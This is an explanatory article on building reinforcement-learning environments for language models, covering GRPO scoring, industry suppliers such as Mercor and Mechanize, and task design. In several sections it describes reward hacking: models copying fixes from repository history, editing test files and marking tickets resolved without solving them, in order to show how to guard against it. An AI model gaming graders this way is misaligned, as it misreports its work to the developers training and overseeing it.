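# Building reinforcement learning environments with AI labour instead of human experts

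## What an RL environment is and why experts were hired to build them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring procedure rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use RL on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. This stage needs a steady supply of tasks, each with a reliable way to score the model's attempts. People wrote many of those tasks, and AI companies came to pay lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers to write them. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, directed by people who know how to design the tasks, and people in the industry disagree about how far AI has replaced the experts.

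An RL environment is the software setting in which a model acts. It consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and whatever determines their effects, such as a file system or the state of a simulated application. A task is one assignment inside an environment, made up of a prompt, a starting state and a grader. The grader is the program, test suite or judging model that scores an attempt; some companies call it a verifier. A rollout is one complete attempt, and a task's pass rate is the share of rollouts that the grader accepts. An environment counts as AI-built if an AI system wrote most of its code, tasks or graders, regardless of who directed the work.

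The meaning of "environment" varies. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, point out that classical RL theory counts the scoring rule as part of the environment, and that some companies use the word for a single container holding a single task. The code for an environment can be quite compact. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid et al., 2025) describes the format the company Prime Intellect uses for its open models: a table with one task per row, a routine that runs the model step by step until a stopping condition, and one or more scoring functions whose weighted results make up the reward.

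### One task from prompt to score

Suppose a user of an open-source date library reports that it rejects 29 February. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 real reports of this kind into a test for language models. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) added 2,438 tasks in the same format for training, drawn from code repositories that SWE-bench does not use.

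The prompt is the text of the bug report, which averages 195 words in SWE-bench. The starting state is the library's code before the fix. These codebases average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, so finding the bug is much of the work.

In Prime Intellect's version, the repository sits in a sandbox, an isolated container where the model can break things without affecting anything outside it. The model has one tool for running text commands and another for editing files. It might search for the function that checks dates, call it with 29 February, read the error, change a line and call it again. It can take up to 200 turns before it submits.

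The grader then runs the repository's tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the repair and should now pass; every SWE-bench task has at least one. The other tests passed before and must still pass, so that a model cannot fix leap years by breaking the handling of other dates. SWE-bench runs a median of 51 of these per task. The rollout scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. When the sandbox crashes, Senghaas and colleagues leave the rollout out of training, since a zero would penalize the model for the sandbox's failure.

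Each SWE-bench task also has a known correct answer, called the reference solution, which is the repair that the library's own programmers accepted. These repairs change about 33 lines on average. Running the tests before and after applying the reference solution shows that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. The model can submit a different repair, as long as it passes the tests.

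That freedom also lets the model cheat. If the sandbox still contains the project's later history, the model can look up the eventual fix and copy it, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees described. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. The training algorithm receives only the score, so it cannot distinguish reward hacking from honest work.

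### How a score changes the model

Training uses the score to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. One widely used procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The earlier standard method trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should score. Instead of using a second model, GRPO has the first attempt the same task several times and compares each rollout's score with the others in its group. DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its first major reasoning model.

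The comparison yields a number called the advantage. For rollout *i* in a group of eight, with rewards r₁ to r₈, it is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

If two of eight rollouts on the date bug pass, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Each passing rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing rollout has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

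In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing rollouts and lowers it for those in the six failures. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. The update doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones within a rollout, so if a passing rollout spent forty turns in the wrong file, the update reinforces those turns along with the repair.

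The same arithmetic for other outcomes gives:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for all eight rollouts. The denominator is also zero, and implementations add a tiny constant to it so that the result is zero rather than an error. The task has then used eight rollouts of compute without giving the algorithm a direction to move the weights. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discarded such groups and sampled more questions until the batch was full. Adding this step to the paper's other changes raised its model's score on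 AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 per cent.

Dividing by the standard deviation is more open to dispute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it favours lopsided groups. A single pass among eight counts for 2.65 and a pass in an evenly split group for 1.00, whereas subtraction alone would give 0.875 and 0.5. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. In either version, the model learns nothing from a group with identical scores, because subtracting the mean reduces them all to zero. Buyers therefore need tasks that the current model passes only some of the time, with graders that can tell passes from failures.

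### From preference ratings to checkable answers

From about 2020, before companies hired experts to build environments, contractors wrote example answers for a language model to imitate, or read two of its answers and marked the better one. Companies used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then used RL to train the language model to score well on it. For *WebGPT* (2021), which answered questions using a web browser, OpenAI got about a quarter of its data from 10 freelancers on the Upwork marketplace and the rest from 46 contractors supplied by Surge AI. For the models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the forerunners of ChatGPT, it hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test to help choose them.

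Brendan Foody, chief executive of the expert-staffing firm Mercor, told an audience of founders in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that low-skilled crowdsourcing gave way to highly skilled experts around 2024. The WebGPT contractors don't fit that account well. They usually had at least an undergraduate degree, OpenAI paid them by the hour, and five of them produced about half the data. The later change seems to have been more in the kind of knowledge the work required than in the level of schooling.

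In the period between the two, the most prominent advances needed fairly little new human labelling. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviews the field each year, dates the start of this period to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Four months later, DeepSeek published a training method. Its R1-Zero model received no human-written examples of reasoning. A rule compared the model's final answer with the known one or ran its program against test cases, and a smaller rule checked the format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek did not use reward models for these problems because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

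People had still written the problems. The 17,000 mathematics questions in *DAPO* came from the web and competition sites, through scraping and manual annotation. A language model then reworded them where necessary so that each answer was a whole number. Exam-setters had written most of the questions years earlier, for other purposes.

### Office software and the demand for experts

No comparable stock of questions and answers exists for most professional work. Developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch, according to the industry analysis *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). "Deep research" products, which search the web and write reports, were an intermediate step. Foody recalls that search was the only tool, so the experts wrote scoring criteria and nobody had to build applications. During 2025 the labs moved on to the programs people use at work.

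Barber and Denain describe later environments that imitate commercial software. In a copy of Excel, the model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. In an imitation Bloomberg terminal, it has to find five-year growth rates for a list of companies. One such clone can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds only one. Their interviewees expected strong growth in these "enterprise workflows", which include work on expense reports, customer records and slides. Mathematics looked less attractive by then. One founder said that maths tasks are easy to make but improve a model less on work unlike the training tasks.

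A software engineer can build the spreadsheet clone, but professionals were hired because they know which spreadsheets a bank needs and which mistakes in them would matter. In the arrangement Kourabi and Patel describe, engineers build the environment, while finance professionals, doctors and lawyers define the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. These professionals are expert contractors, whom a company pays, usually by the hour or the task, to write or check training tasks. By October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026).

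In his talk, Foody gives an example from law. Lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins wrote a scenario based on one of their own projects. They outlined a data room (the documents that lawyers review in a transaction) down to the file sizes. AI models helped fill it, and Mercor loaded the documents into clones of Google's office programs. One prompt is a question about a company's maximum total liability under a petroleum statute. The lawyers then wrote a rubric, a list of criteria that a judging model uses to score work with no single correct answer.

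Foody argues that a model cannot also write the rubric, because it cannot reliably identify its own errors. A rubric that the best available model wrote to improve itself might be half wrong, which is too much noise for training. Foody allows exceptions for mathematics, for some coding and security work, and for any model that learns from tasks a stronger one has created. Mercor sells the labour that Foody says is necessary, which is a reason for caution. The argument also applies only to tasks and rubrics at the limit of what the best models can do. It does not rule out automating the documents, the applications or anything below that limit.

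### Who supplies environments

AI companies do some of this work themselves. OpenAI has been building its own human-data team and runs a private platform for contractors called Feather, according to Kourabi and Patel, and xAI has recruited "AI tutors" since its launch. An in-house team lets a company avoid paying a supplier's margin and keep its training priorities secret. In some fields, especially AI research, the company's own staff are the experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently taken substantially more of this work in-house.

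Environment vendors sell finished environments and tasks to AI developers. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such vendors at the start of 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Mechanize concentrates on software engineering, while others copy websites or combine imitations of Slack and Salesforce into a simulated workplace.

Expert-staffing firms such as Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake started by supplying experts. Barber and Denain class them as traditional data providers that now also sell environments. Their main advantage is speed, since they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire for it. They also picked up business lost by Scale AI, once among the largest data contractors, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. Several labs largely stopped buying from Scale after Meta absorbed most of it, because they did not want Meta to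 learn which data they valued.

Environment vendors and staffing firms are becoming harder to tell apart. Kourabi and Patel list Turing among the environment companies, and Mercor now sells mostly by the task or as ready-made datasets, with hourly experts a small and shrinking part of its business. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment vendor (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Investors have backed the combination, with $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Software makers also take part, since a company like Salesforce or Slack knows the quirks of its own product better than anyone who copies it.

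### The Epoch AI interview study

Much of what outsiders know about this market comes from an early 2026 article by Chris Barber, a guest author, and JS Denain, who works at Epoch AI. They gathered views from 18 people, nine in calls and nine by text or email, and four more people checked claims without contributing any of their own. The 18 came from environment startups, frontier labs (the developers of the most capable models) and "neolabs", newer model developers such as the coding company Cursor. Barber and Denain asked what form environments and tasks take, how labs use them, what makes them good and where the industry is likely to go.

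The article identifies its interviewees only by role, without giving the number from each kind of employer. Many of the quotations come from founders of environment startups, who have a product to sell. Some findings have support from both sides of the market. A founder and a neolab researcher gave the same price range for a task, and people in different positions named reward hacking as a leading worry. Other findings rest on a single remark. The study also did not measure how much of the work was done by people and how much by AI systems, so it is better evidence about practice and priorities than about those shares. It appeared in Gradient Updates, Epoch AI's newsletter for more opinionated pieces, and gives Barber and Denain's views, not the institute's. They expected the picture to look quite different within a year.

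## Who and what builds the labs' environments now

Professionals, software engineers and AI systems all help build environments, and companies divide the work among them in different ways. The work includes deciding what a task should test, writing the code and documents, writing the grader and checking the result. AI may do one of these jobs while people do the others, so a company can use a great deal of AI labour and still depend on experts.

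| Arrangement | What people do | What AI systems do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts assisted by models | Write the tasks, solutions and rubrics | Fill in supporting documents and other background material | Mercor's legal tasks |
| Engineers directing coding agents | Choose the task, steer the agents and judge the result | Write most of the code and tests, and analyse rollouts | Mechanize's software tasks |
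| Generation pipelines | Design the process | Write environments, tasks and graders in bulk | Some of the agent tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2 |

AI-built environments can come from coding agents directed by an engineer or from generation pipelines, but the human labour involved differs greatly. The engineer may spend a week on a single task, whereas nobody writes the individual tasks in a pipeline.

### How Mechanize builds a task

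Mechanize, which sells software engineering tasks to AI developers, has described its working methods for prospective job applicants. One engineer is responsible for each task from the first idea to the final checks, which takes about a week. Engineers write little code themselves, because the company considers that too slow. They prompt coding agents to implement features, write tests and analyse the transcripts of other agents' attempts at the task.

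In principle, almost anything a coding agent struggles with could become a task, but Mechanize has found it more efficient for the engineer to start with a specific weakness in current models and design the task around it. A task might require the model to question a simulated colleague to trace a subtle display bug, or to test a new feature and report any faults. New recruits tend to underestimate what agents can do with quick feedback and many chances to correct themselves, so Mechanize advises them to take their first idea and make it ten times harder.

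The engineer then writes the grader, which usually combines software tests with a rubric for a judging model. Tests are reliable, but they require the prompt to specify details that a real client would leave open. A judging model can handle a wider range of solutions, but it may score the same work differently each time. The first version is rarely good enough, and the engineer spends most of the week revising it. Progress can be slow because long rollouts have to finish before the engineer knows whether a change has helped.

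Each task also needs an explanation of why the best models fail it, based on many rollouts. Mechanize wants failures such as a model settling an ambiguous design question itself instead of asking the people affected. It rejects failures that the task's designer caused. In one case, the prompt told the model to push its work to the main branch. The model copied the repository and pushed to the copy's main branch. The grader checked only the original and gave a score of zero. An engineer who counted the zeros without reading the transcripts could have mistaken a badly worded prompt for a difficult task.

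At Mechanize, AI now does most of the typing and much of the reading, but each task still takes an engineer about a week. At that pace, thirty engineers would finish about 1,500 tasks in a fifty-week year. Better coding agents won't necessarily raise that number, because Mechanize needs tasks that the best models fail, and those tasks become more elaborate as the models improve. The company expects some future tasks to need teams of engineers, even as it automates more of the process.

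Mechanize's engineers are also experts in what they are testing. The company's job advertisement, *Software Engineer*, offers a base salary of $350,000, with bonuses that can exceed the salary for top performers. Applicants need no background in machine learning, but they must be able to program and have a good sense of where coding agents fail. Mechanize can manage without separate expert contractors because the engineers directing the agents already know how to write good software. An engineer directing the same agents to build a tax or surgery task would have to get knowledge of that field from somewhere else.

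Mechanize has a commercial reason to emphasise its checking, which it presents as the difference between its tasks and public benchmarks built from open-source code. Its description of the daily routine is probably reliable, since new employees would soon notice if it were wrong.

### Google's deal for the Mechanize team

*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (The Next Web, August 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's employees and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, leaving the company independent. The deal under discussion was worth more than $1.5 billion, which might have been split between licence fees, salaries, founders and investors.

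Google completed the deal, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of a later Business Insider report. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder and former chief executive of Mechanize, lists August on LinkedIn as the start of his job at Google DeepMind. More than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved too. Mechanize has a new chief executive and is expected to continue its other business.

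The people who joined Google work mainly on midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on text and its later refinement. Environments are useful there too. Barber and Denain describe developers collecting successful rollouts and training a model to imitate them, so a team that builds tasks can also supply worked examples.

The deal suggests that engineers who could direct coding agents well were scarce in the summer of 2026. Google would have had less reason to pursue a team of about 35 people if it could have produced equally good tasks by prompting its own models. Google was also in a hurry because its Gemini models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic at coding, so it may have paid partly for speed. Mechanize's backers include Jeff Dean, who was Google's chief scientist until he left a few days before news of the talks came out.

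### What OpenAI asks of its contractors

Outside software, AI developers still ask professionals to supply the content of tasks. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) draws on documents from a project covering fields such as animal husbandry, aviation and music composition. Contractors were to develop tasks that reflected real work in their occupations. One contractor said the group understood that they were "basically training AI to replace us".

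OpenAI has also worked with Handshake AI, one of the expert-staffing firms, to collect people's existing work. Contractors upload files from past or current jobs, with the request behind each one, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a report in Wired. OpenAI provided a tool called Superstar Scrubbing to help them remove confidential material. The original request can serve as a prompt and the finished file as a reference solution. A consultant who uploads an old presentation contributes expertise without spending days writing a new task, so experts' billed hours can understate how much a developer relies on them.

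Expert-staffing firms use AI heavily in their own operations. Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employees' salaries, according to Foody. The salary figure excludes contractors' pay, which is Mercor's largest expense. The comparison also doesn't show what the models are used for, apart from jobs such as filling the data room in Foody's legal example. However, Mercor's contracts prohibit its experts from using language models to complete their projects. In practice, "experts assisted by models" often means that the staffing firm decides where to use AI, with little input from the expert.

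### Mercor's expert hours

Mercor reported 2.5 million hours of expert work for the second quarter of 2026, the equivalent of about 4,800 people working 40 hours a week. In its job advertisements, Mercor says that more than 30,000 experts earn money through it and that together they make over $3 million a day, or about $100 each per day. If 30,000 people had shared the quarter's hours equally, each would have worked a little over six hours a week, so most of the work is probably part-time.

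Foody's November funding announcement gives a much larger number, more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid" to train models. Judging by the job advertisements, it seems that most of these people have signed up but are not currently earning anything.

Mercor's revenue is consistent with rising demand. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and paid about two thirds of that, roughly $410 million, to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which draws on an article in The Information. The research firm Sacra estimates in its company profile *Mercor* that gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Mercor grew even though Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March.

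These figures strongly suggest that AI developers still need experts. Developers of AI models accounted for about 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have some of the best models available for generating tasks. They would be unlikely to pay so much for human work that their own systems could do equally well.

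However, the hours are a poor measure of who builds environments. They include time spent rating chatbot answers and evaluating finished models, and Mercor's total does not separate out the hours spent on RL tasks. Total hours can also rise while AI does a larger share of the work. If a developer orders four times as many tasks and each needs half as much expert time, expert hours double.

Mercor's own forecasts suggest that experts will receive a smaller share of its revenue. Its gross margin, the portion of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was about 27 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46 per cent in 2027 and 56 per cent in 2030. A 56 per cent margin would leave 44 cents of each dollar for all direct costs, whereas contractors alone now receive about 67 cents. Automation could explain part of the increase, but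 so could selling the same dataset to several customers, which brings in more revenue without additional expert hours.

Mercor also expects AI developers' share of its revenue to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells evaluation and training services to other businesses. Its total hours could therefore keep growing even if the labs needed fewer experts. The company has a direct interest in how people read these numbers, since it raised money in 2026 by arguing that better models increase demand for specialised knowledge.

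Mercor is investing in work that replaces some human rating. When a person judges every answer, more training requires more human hours. Once someone has built a grader for an RL environment, it can score thousands of rollouts. Deeptune, which Mercor bought in July, had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Foody had personally backed Deeptune before the purchase, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

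### In-house teams and automated production

There is little evidence that AI has replaced outside experts as labs move environment building in-house. Job postings cited by Barber and Denain show that Anthropic and xAI were hiring people to build environments. OpenAI still uses contractors, but through its own private platform instead of a middleman. A lab that cancels a vendor's contract may be replacing the vendor's experts with its own staff, with freelancers it manages directly or with AI.

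Some developers can reduce the need for expert authors by using information they already have. Cursor, for example, can turn data on how customers use its product into training tasks. Barber and Denain think business software companies that partner with AI companies probably help build environments too. Such partnerships include Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe. The detailed terms are not known, so it is unclear how much of the building the software companies do.

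By early 2026, AI was already writing many imitation websites and applications. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders let an AI write the software and hardly check it, and thought this had produced a large number of useless environments. "Everyone" is an exaggeration from a single interviewee, but AI labour had become common in writing this kind of software before it had become dependable, so a count of AI-built environments would include the bad ones.

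Generation pipelines are the most automated method. DeepSeek used one to make some of the agent tasks for its V3.2 model, and AI wrote both the tasks and the software around them. These pipelines have no regular role for expert contractors. Their designers still decide what kinds of task to produce and which results to discard, but they do so once for a whole batch, whereas a Mechanize engineer does so for each task.

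This arrangement is the strongest case for replacing human experts, and it applies most naturally where a program can check the answer. It does not show that the same labs have automated the writing of their legal or medical tasks. OpenAI's projects with pilots and farmers and Mercor's continuing growth suggest that developers buy expert work in some fields and generate tasks automatically in others.

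### Contractors dismissed for using AI

Some contractors have lost their jobs for trying to automate their own part of the work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. All three said the rules prohibited reviewers from using AI, and two said people had been dismissed for it. One shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which referred to problems with the "authenticity" of the person's work. Another said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught.

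The contractors were rating ChatGPT's responses or checking one another's work, and nothing indicates that they were building RL environments. In one project, called Lily, hundreds of people read real users' conversations and criticised the answers. They looked for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and for answers that made ChatGPT sound too human.

The ban on AI extended to Grammarly and machine translation, which reviewers could not use even for writing comments. OpenAI's projects also prohibited AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, so reviewers had to look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions were not to explain their suspicions, because that would help people hide their use of AI. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it removes experts from a project as soon as it confirms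 that they used AI to complete a task.

An AI company that automates much of its other work still has reason to object to this, because it buys human ratings to learn what people think of an answer. If a contractor submits a model's opinion instead, the company pays human wages for something it could have generated itself at much lower cost. The rating may also repeat the fault it was supposed to detect. For example, if a model flatters users and prefers the more flattering of two answers, a contractor on Project Lily who relied on it would approve the flattering answers that OpenAI was trying to detect.

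Raters who use AI secretly make the problem worse. A company that openly automates rating can choose the model, compare its ratings with those of people and stop using it where the two disagree. That comparison no longer works if some of the supposedly human ratings also came from a model. Software is easier to check, because an engineer can run a test suite against a reference solution regardless of who wrote the tests. No equivalent procedure exists for deciding whether an answer is too flattering. This helps explain why Mechanize tells its engineers to use AI for almost everything, while Mercor removes experts for using it at all.

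Companies that buy human judgement are willing to automate it when they control the process. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that handled rating work for Google, was developing AI tools to rate chatbot responses while its employees were still rating them, according to internal papers described by the Deccan Herald. More than 200 people doing this work, many with advanced degrees, were laid off in 2025. One was told only that the project was being reduced, so it is unclear whether the tools caused the layoffs.

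A rule against AI doesn't guarantee careful human work either. A fourth contractor, who had helped to train models for several companies, told Cox that they had sometimes chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Months earlier, a researcher at a newer model developer had raised a related worry with Barber and Denain, asking how a company could know that its contractors were "not just using LLMs". Reviewers who rely on writing style and speed will miss some contractors who use LLMs, so Mercor's 2.5 million expert hours probably include some work that AI did.

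## The design knowledge behind a useful environment

Design knowledge means knowing which tasks will teach a model something, how to grade them soundly and how they tend to fail. It includes more than subject expertise and the ability to write code. An accountant can tell whether a revenue table is right, and a coding agent can build the spreadsheet that holds it, but the designer of a good training task also has to predict what a model will do over thousands of rollouts if a wrong answer scores as well as a right one.

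Some of the most detailed public writing on the subject comes from people who review other people's tasks. Bercovich (2026) is a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, which tests how well AI agents work at a computer's command line. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* argues that many tasks are bad because they are written like prompts. People add hints, emphasis and repetition to a prompt to help the model succeed, but a benchmark task has to test whether the model can succeed without them. Most of the faults Bercovich lists also spoil training tasks, even though a model must sometimes pass those in order to learn.

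### A spreadsheet task and its repair

Suppose a designer wants a task about quarterly revenue. Each row of the workbook records one transaction, with its region, amount and type ("sale" or "refund"). Refunds appear as positive numbers, so only the type column distinguishes them from sales. In the North region, sales total $100,000 and refunds total $8,000, so net revenue is $92,000.

The first version of the prompt asks for a professional summary with a table by region, bold headings, currency symbols and a total row, and the grader checks for each of these. The grader passes a model that adds up the amount column and wrongly reports $108,000 for the North, but fails one that reports the correct $92,000 in a plain table. If both answers occur in the same group of rollouts, the training update makes the wrong one more likely.

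| Part of the task | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Make a professional revenue summary with a total row, bold headings and currency symbols | Report each region's net revenue on a sheet called Summary, using formulas that still work if the transactions change |
| Starting state | Tidy rows with no explanation of refunds | The same rows with some misspelled regions, and a sheet of notes on how the company records refunds |
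| Grader | Looks for the requested formatting | Compares every figure with the correct one, then swaps in new transactions and checks again |
| Reference solution | Types in the finished figures | Inspects the columns, finds the refunds and builds the formulas |

The repairs follow several of Bercovich's rules. The prompt describes the result and leaves the method to the model. The grader uses data the model has not seen, so the model can no longer pass by typing in the expected numbers. The reference solution has to find the refunds using only information the model also has. When a reference solution goes straight to the answer, its author may have relied on knowledge that nobody else could have.

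An accountant would contribute the rule about refunds, and would also notice the harder question of which quarter should bear the refund when a customer buys something in September and returns it in October. The notes have to specify the quarter, or a competent model will fail for choosing a different convention. A coding agent could write the workbook and the second set of transactions. Noticing that the initial grader rewards formatting takes little knowledge of accounting or programming, but the designer has to ask what the laziest passing answer would look like.

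Asking the same question also helps find faults in environments for other fields. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W describes a customer-support environment that rewards the agent when a ticket's status changes to "resolved". The quickest way to earn the reward is to change the status without solving the customer's problem. People usually learn to expect such shortcuts by reading many rollouts, and Auriel W, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, has read thousands.

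### Where models fail and which failures matter

Professionals know what is difficult for people, but the same things are not always difficult for a model. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but an interactive text menu can stop it completely. Bercovich recalls GPT-5 getting stuck in nano, a simple text editor. People find such weaknesses by running the task several times and reading what went wrong.

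A researcher at one of the newer developers told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of current models. Another interviewee thought the best designers were probably the people who had made benchmarks that others use. Knowledge of models' limits also goes out of date. Many tasks that seemed reasonable to Bercovich for the second version of Terminal-Bench would have been too easy by April 2026.

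Some failures aren't worth training on. Bercovich calls it a clerical error when a model puts a dollar sign in a field that should hold only a number, and considers a task that depends on such an error uninteresting. Adding more of the same work to a task doesn't help much either, nor does limiting the computer's memory without telling the model. Bercovich prefers tasks in which the model has to work out an approach before it starts.

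One of Bercovich's own tasks requires the agent to install Windows XP inside a simulated computer. The instructions are short, but the installer keeps stopping for someone to click a button, so the agent has to build a modified installation disc that answers every question in advance. The grader searches the virtual disk for 12 Windows files, compares the login screen with reference images and looks for a picture that exists only if the setup scripts created the right user account. A shortcut that satisfied one check would probably fail another. The task still missed the official first release because it took too long to run.

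Whether a failure matters also depends on who will use the model. The misplaced dollar sign is trivial in a test of reasoning, but it could stop a company's payroll software from importing a file. Judging this takes knowledge of how people use these tools in practice, which Barber and Denain's interviewees called product sense. A payroll expert may know how people use payroll software without knowing which payroll jobs they are starting to give to AI.

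### How much of a real system to copy

In *RL Environments are Worthless*, the vendor Chakra Labs argues that spending months making an imitation of Slack look exactly like the original is often misplaced effort, because AI developers are buying tasks and the environment is only a means of delivering them. Chakra sells task design, so the title is partly a sales pitch. Still, the faults that Auriel W lists concern how an environment behaves far more than how it looks.

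The designer needs to reproduce whatever the model's decisions depend on, including the flaws in real data. For example, a simulated customer database can return information several minutes old when it is busy. The model then makes a sensible decision from the old record, receives a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Another environment can return a default value when a request takes too long, so the model never learns to try again. Real customer records also have typing errors and missing fields, and a model trained only on clean records may fail when it encounters them.

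An environment sometimes has to be less realistic so that it can be repeatable. Training needs many attempts from the same starting point, and the real world rarely allows that. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this point in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout at once, and nobody can replay a day's trading in a real market. Kyle Corbitt, who runs a model-training team at the cloud company CoreWeave, says in Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook* that the ideal environment can save its state at any moment and continue from there.

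Unreliable software can ruin a well-designed environment. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose disappointing results could not be fixed by adjusting the training settings alone. An audit of a sample of early rollouts found that about 16 per cent contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. After the developers repaired the sandbox, the error rate fell below 2 per cent and training collapsed about a tenth as often. Auriel W's rule of thumb is to stop and fix the environment once its own failures exceed 5 per cent.

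A researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should also resemble one another and draw on common skills. A designer could group the revenue task with tasks on expense claims and stock levels, since all three require the model to find out how a company keeps its records before calculating anything. Practice on one should then help with the others.

Environments can also be too similar to one another. Corbitt points out that someone who builds five environments will probably make similar assumptions and take similar shortcuts in all five, so the model learns less from them than it would from five more varied environments. He says that AI labs at least weakly prefer to use many vendors for this reason. The same concern applies to a single AI system that writes thousands of environments. One way to add variety is to change the agent harness, the software through which the model works. Xiaomi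 used several harnesses to train the models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), and the paper reports that varying both harness and task helped the models generalize.

### Passing the knowledge to an AI builder

An AI system that builds environments can receive design knowledge as written instructions or as feedback on its work. The most basic instruction is a specification. For the revenue task, the specification would name the skill being tested, list what the model can see and define a correct answer. It should also describe wrong answers that must fail, such as the $108,000 total.

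A prompt template makes those instructions reusable. The template might leave blanks for the industry and the type of record, and tell the builder each time to hide a second dataset from the model and confirm that three plausible wrong answers fail. A good template can improve thousands of tasks, but a mistake in it will affect all of them.

Worked examples can convey what is hard to put into rules. When Terminal-Bench began accepting tasks for its third version, the reviewers rejected the first several proposals. Once someone submitted a good one, many more followed. The human contributors already had written guidelines, so the example seems to have supplied something the guidelines lacked. A language model can also work from examples, and a designer can put a weak task and its repaired version in the prompt.

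Checklists of past failures are the most fully developed form of written design knowledge. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists six ways that scores went wrong in a training system for coding agents. Before defences were added, models read the project's history at rates of 4.6 to 20.5 per cent and edited the test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4 per cent. The system now reduces the history to a single entry while the model works and withholds the tests until grading. It also reports an incomplete installation as a setup failure instead of giving the model a zero. A coding agent can apply these remedies without rediscovering the reasons for them.

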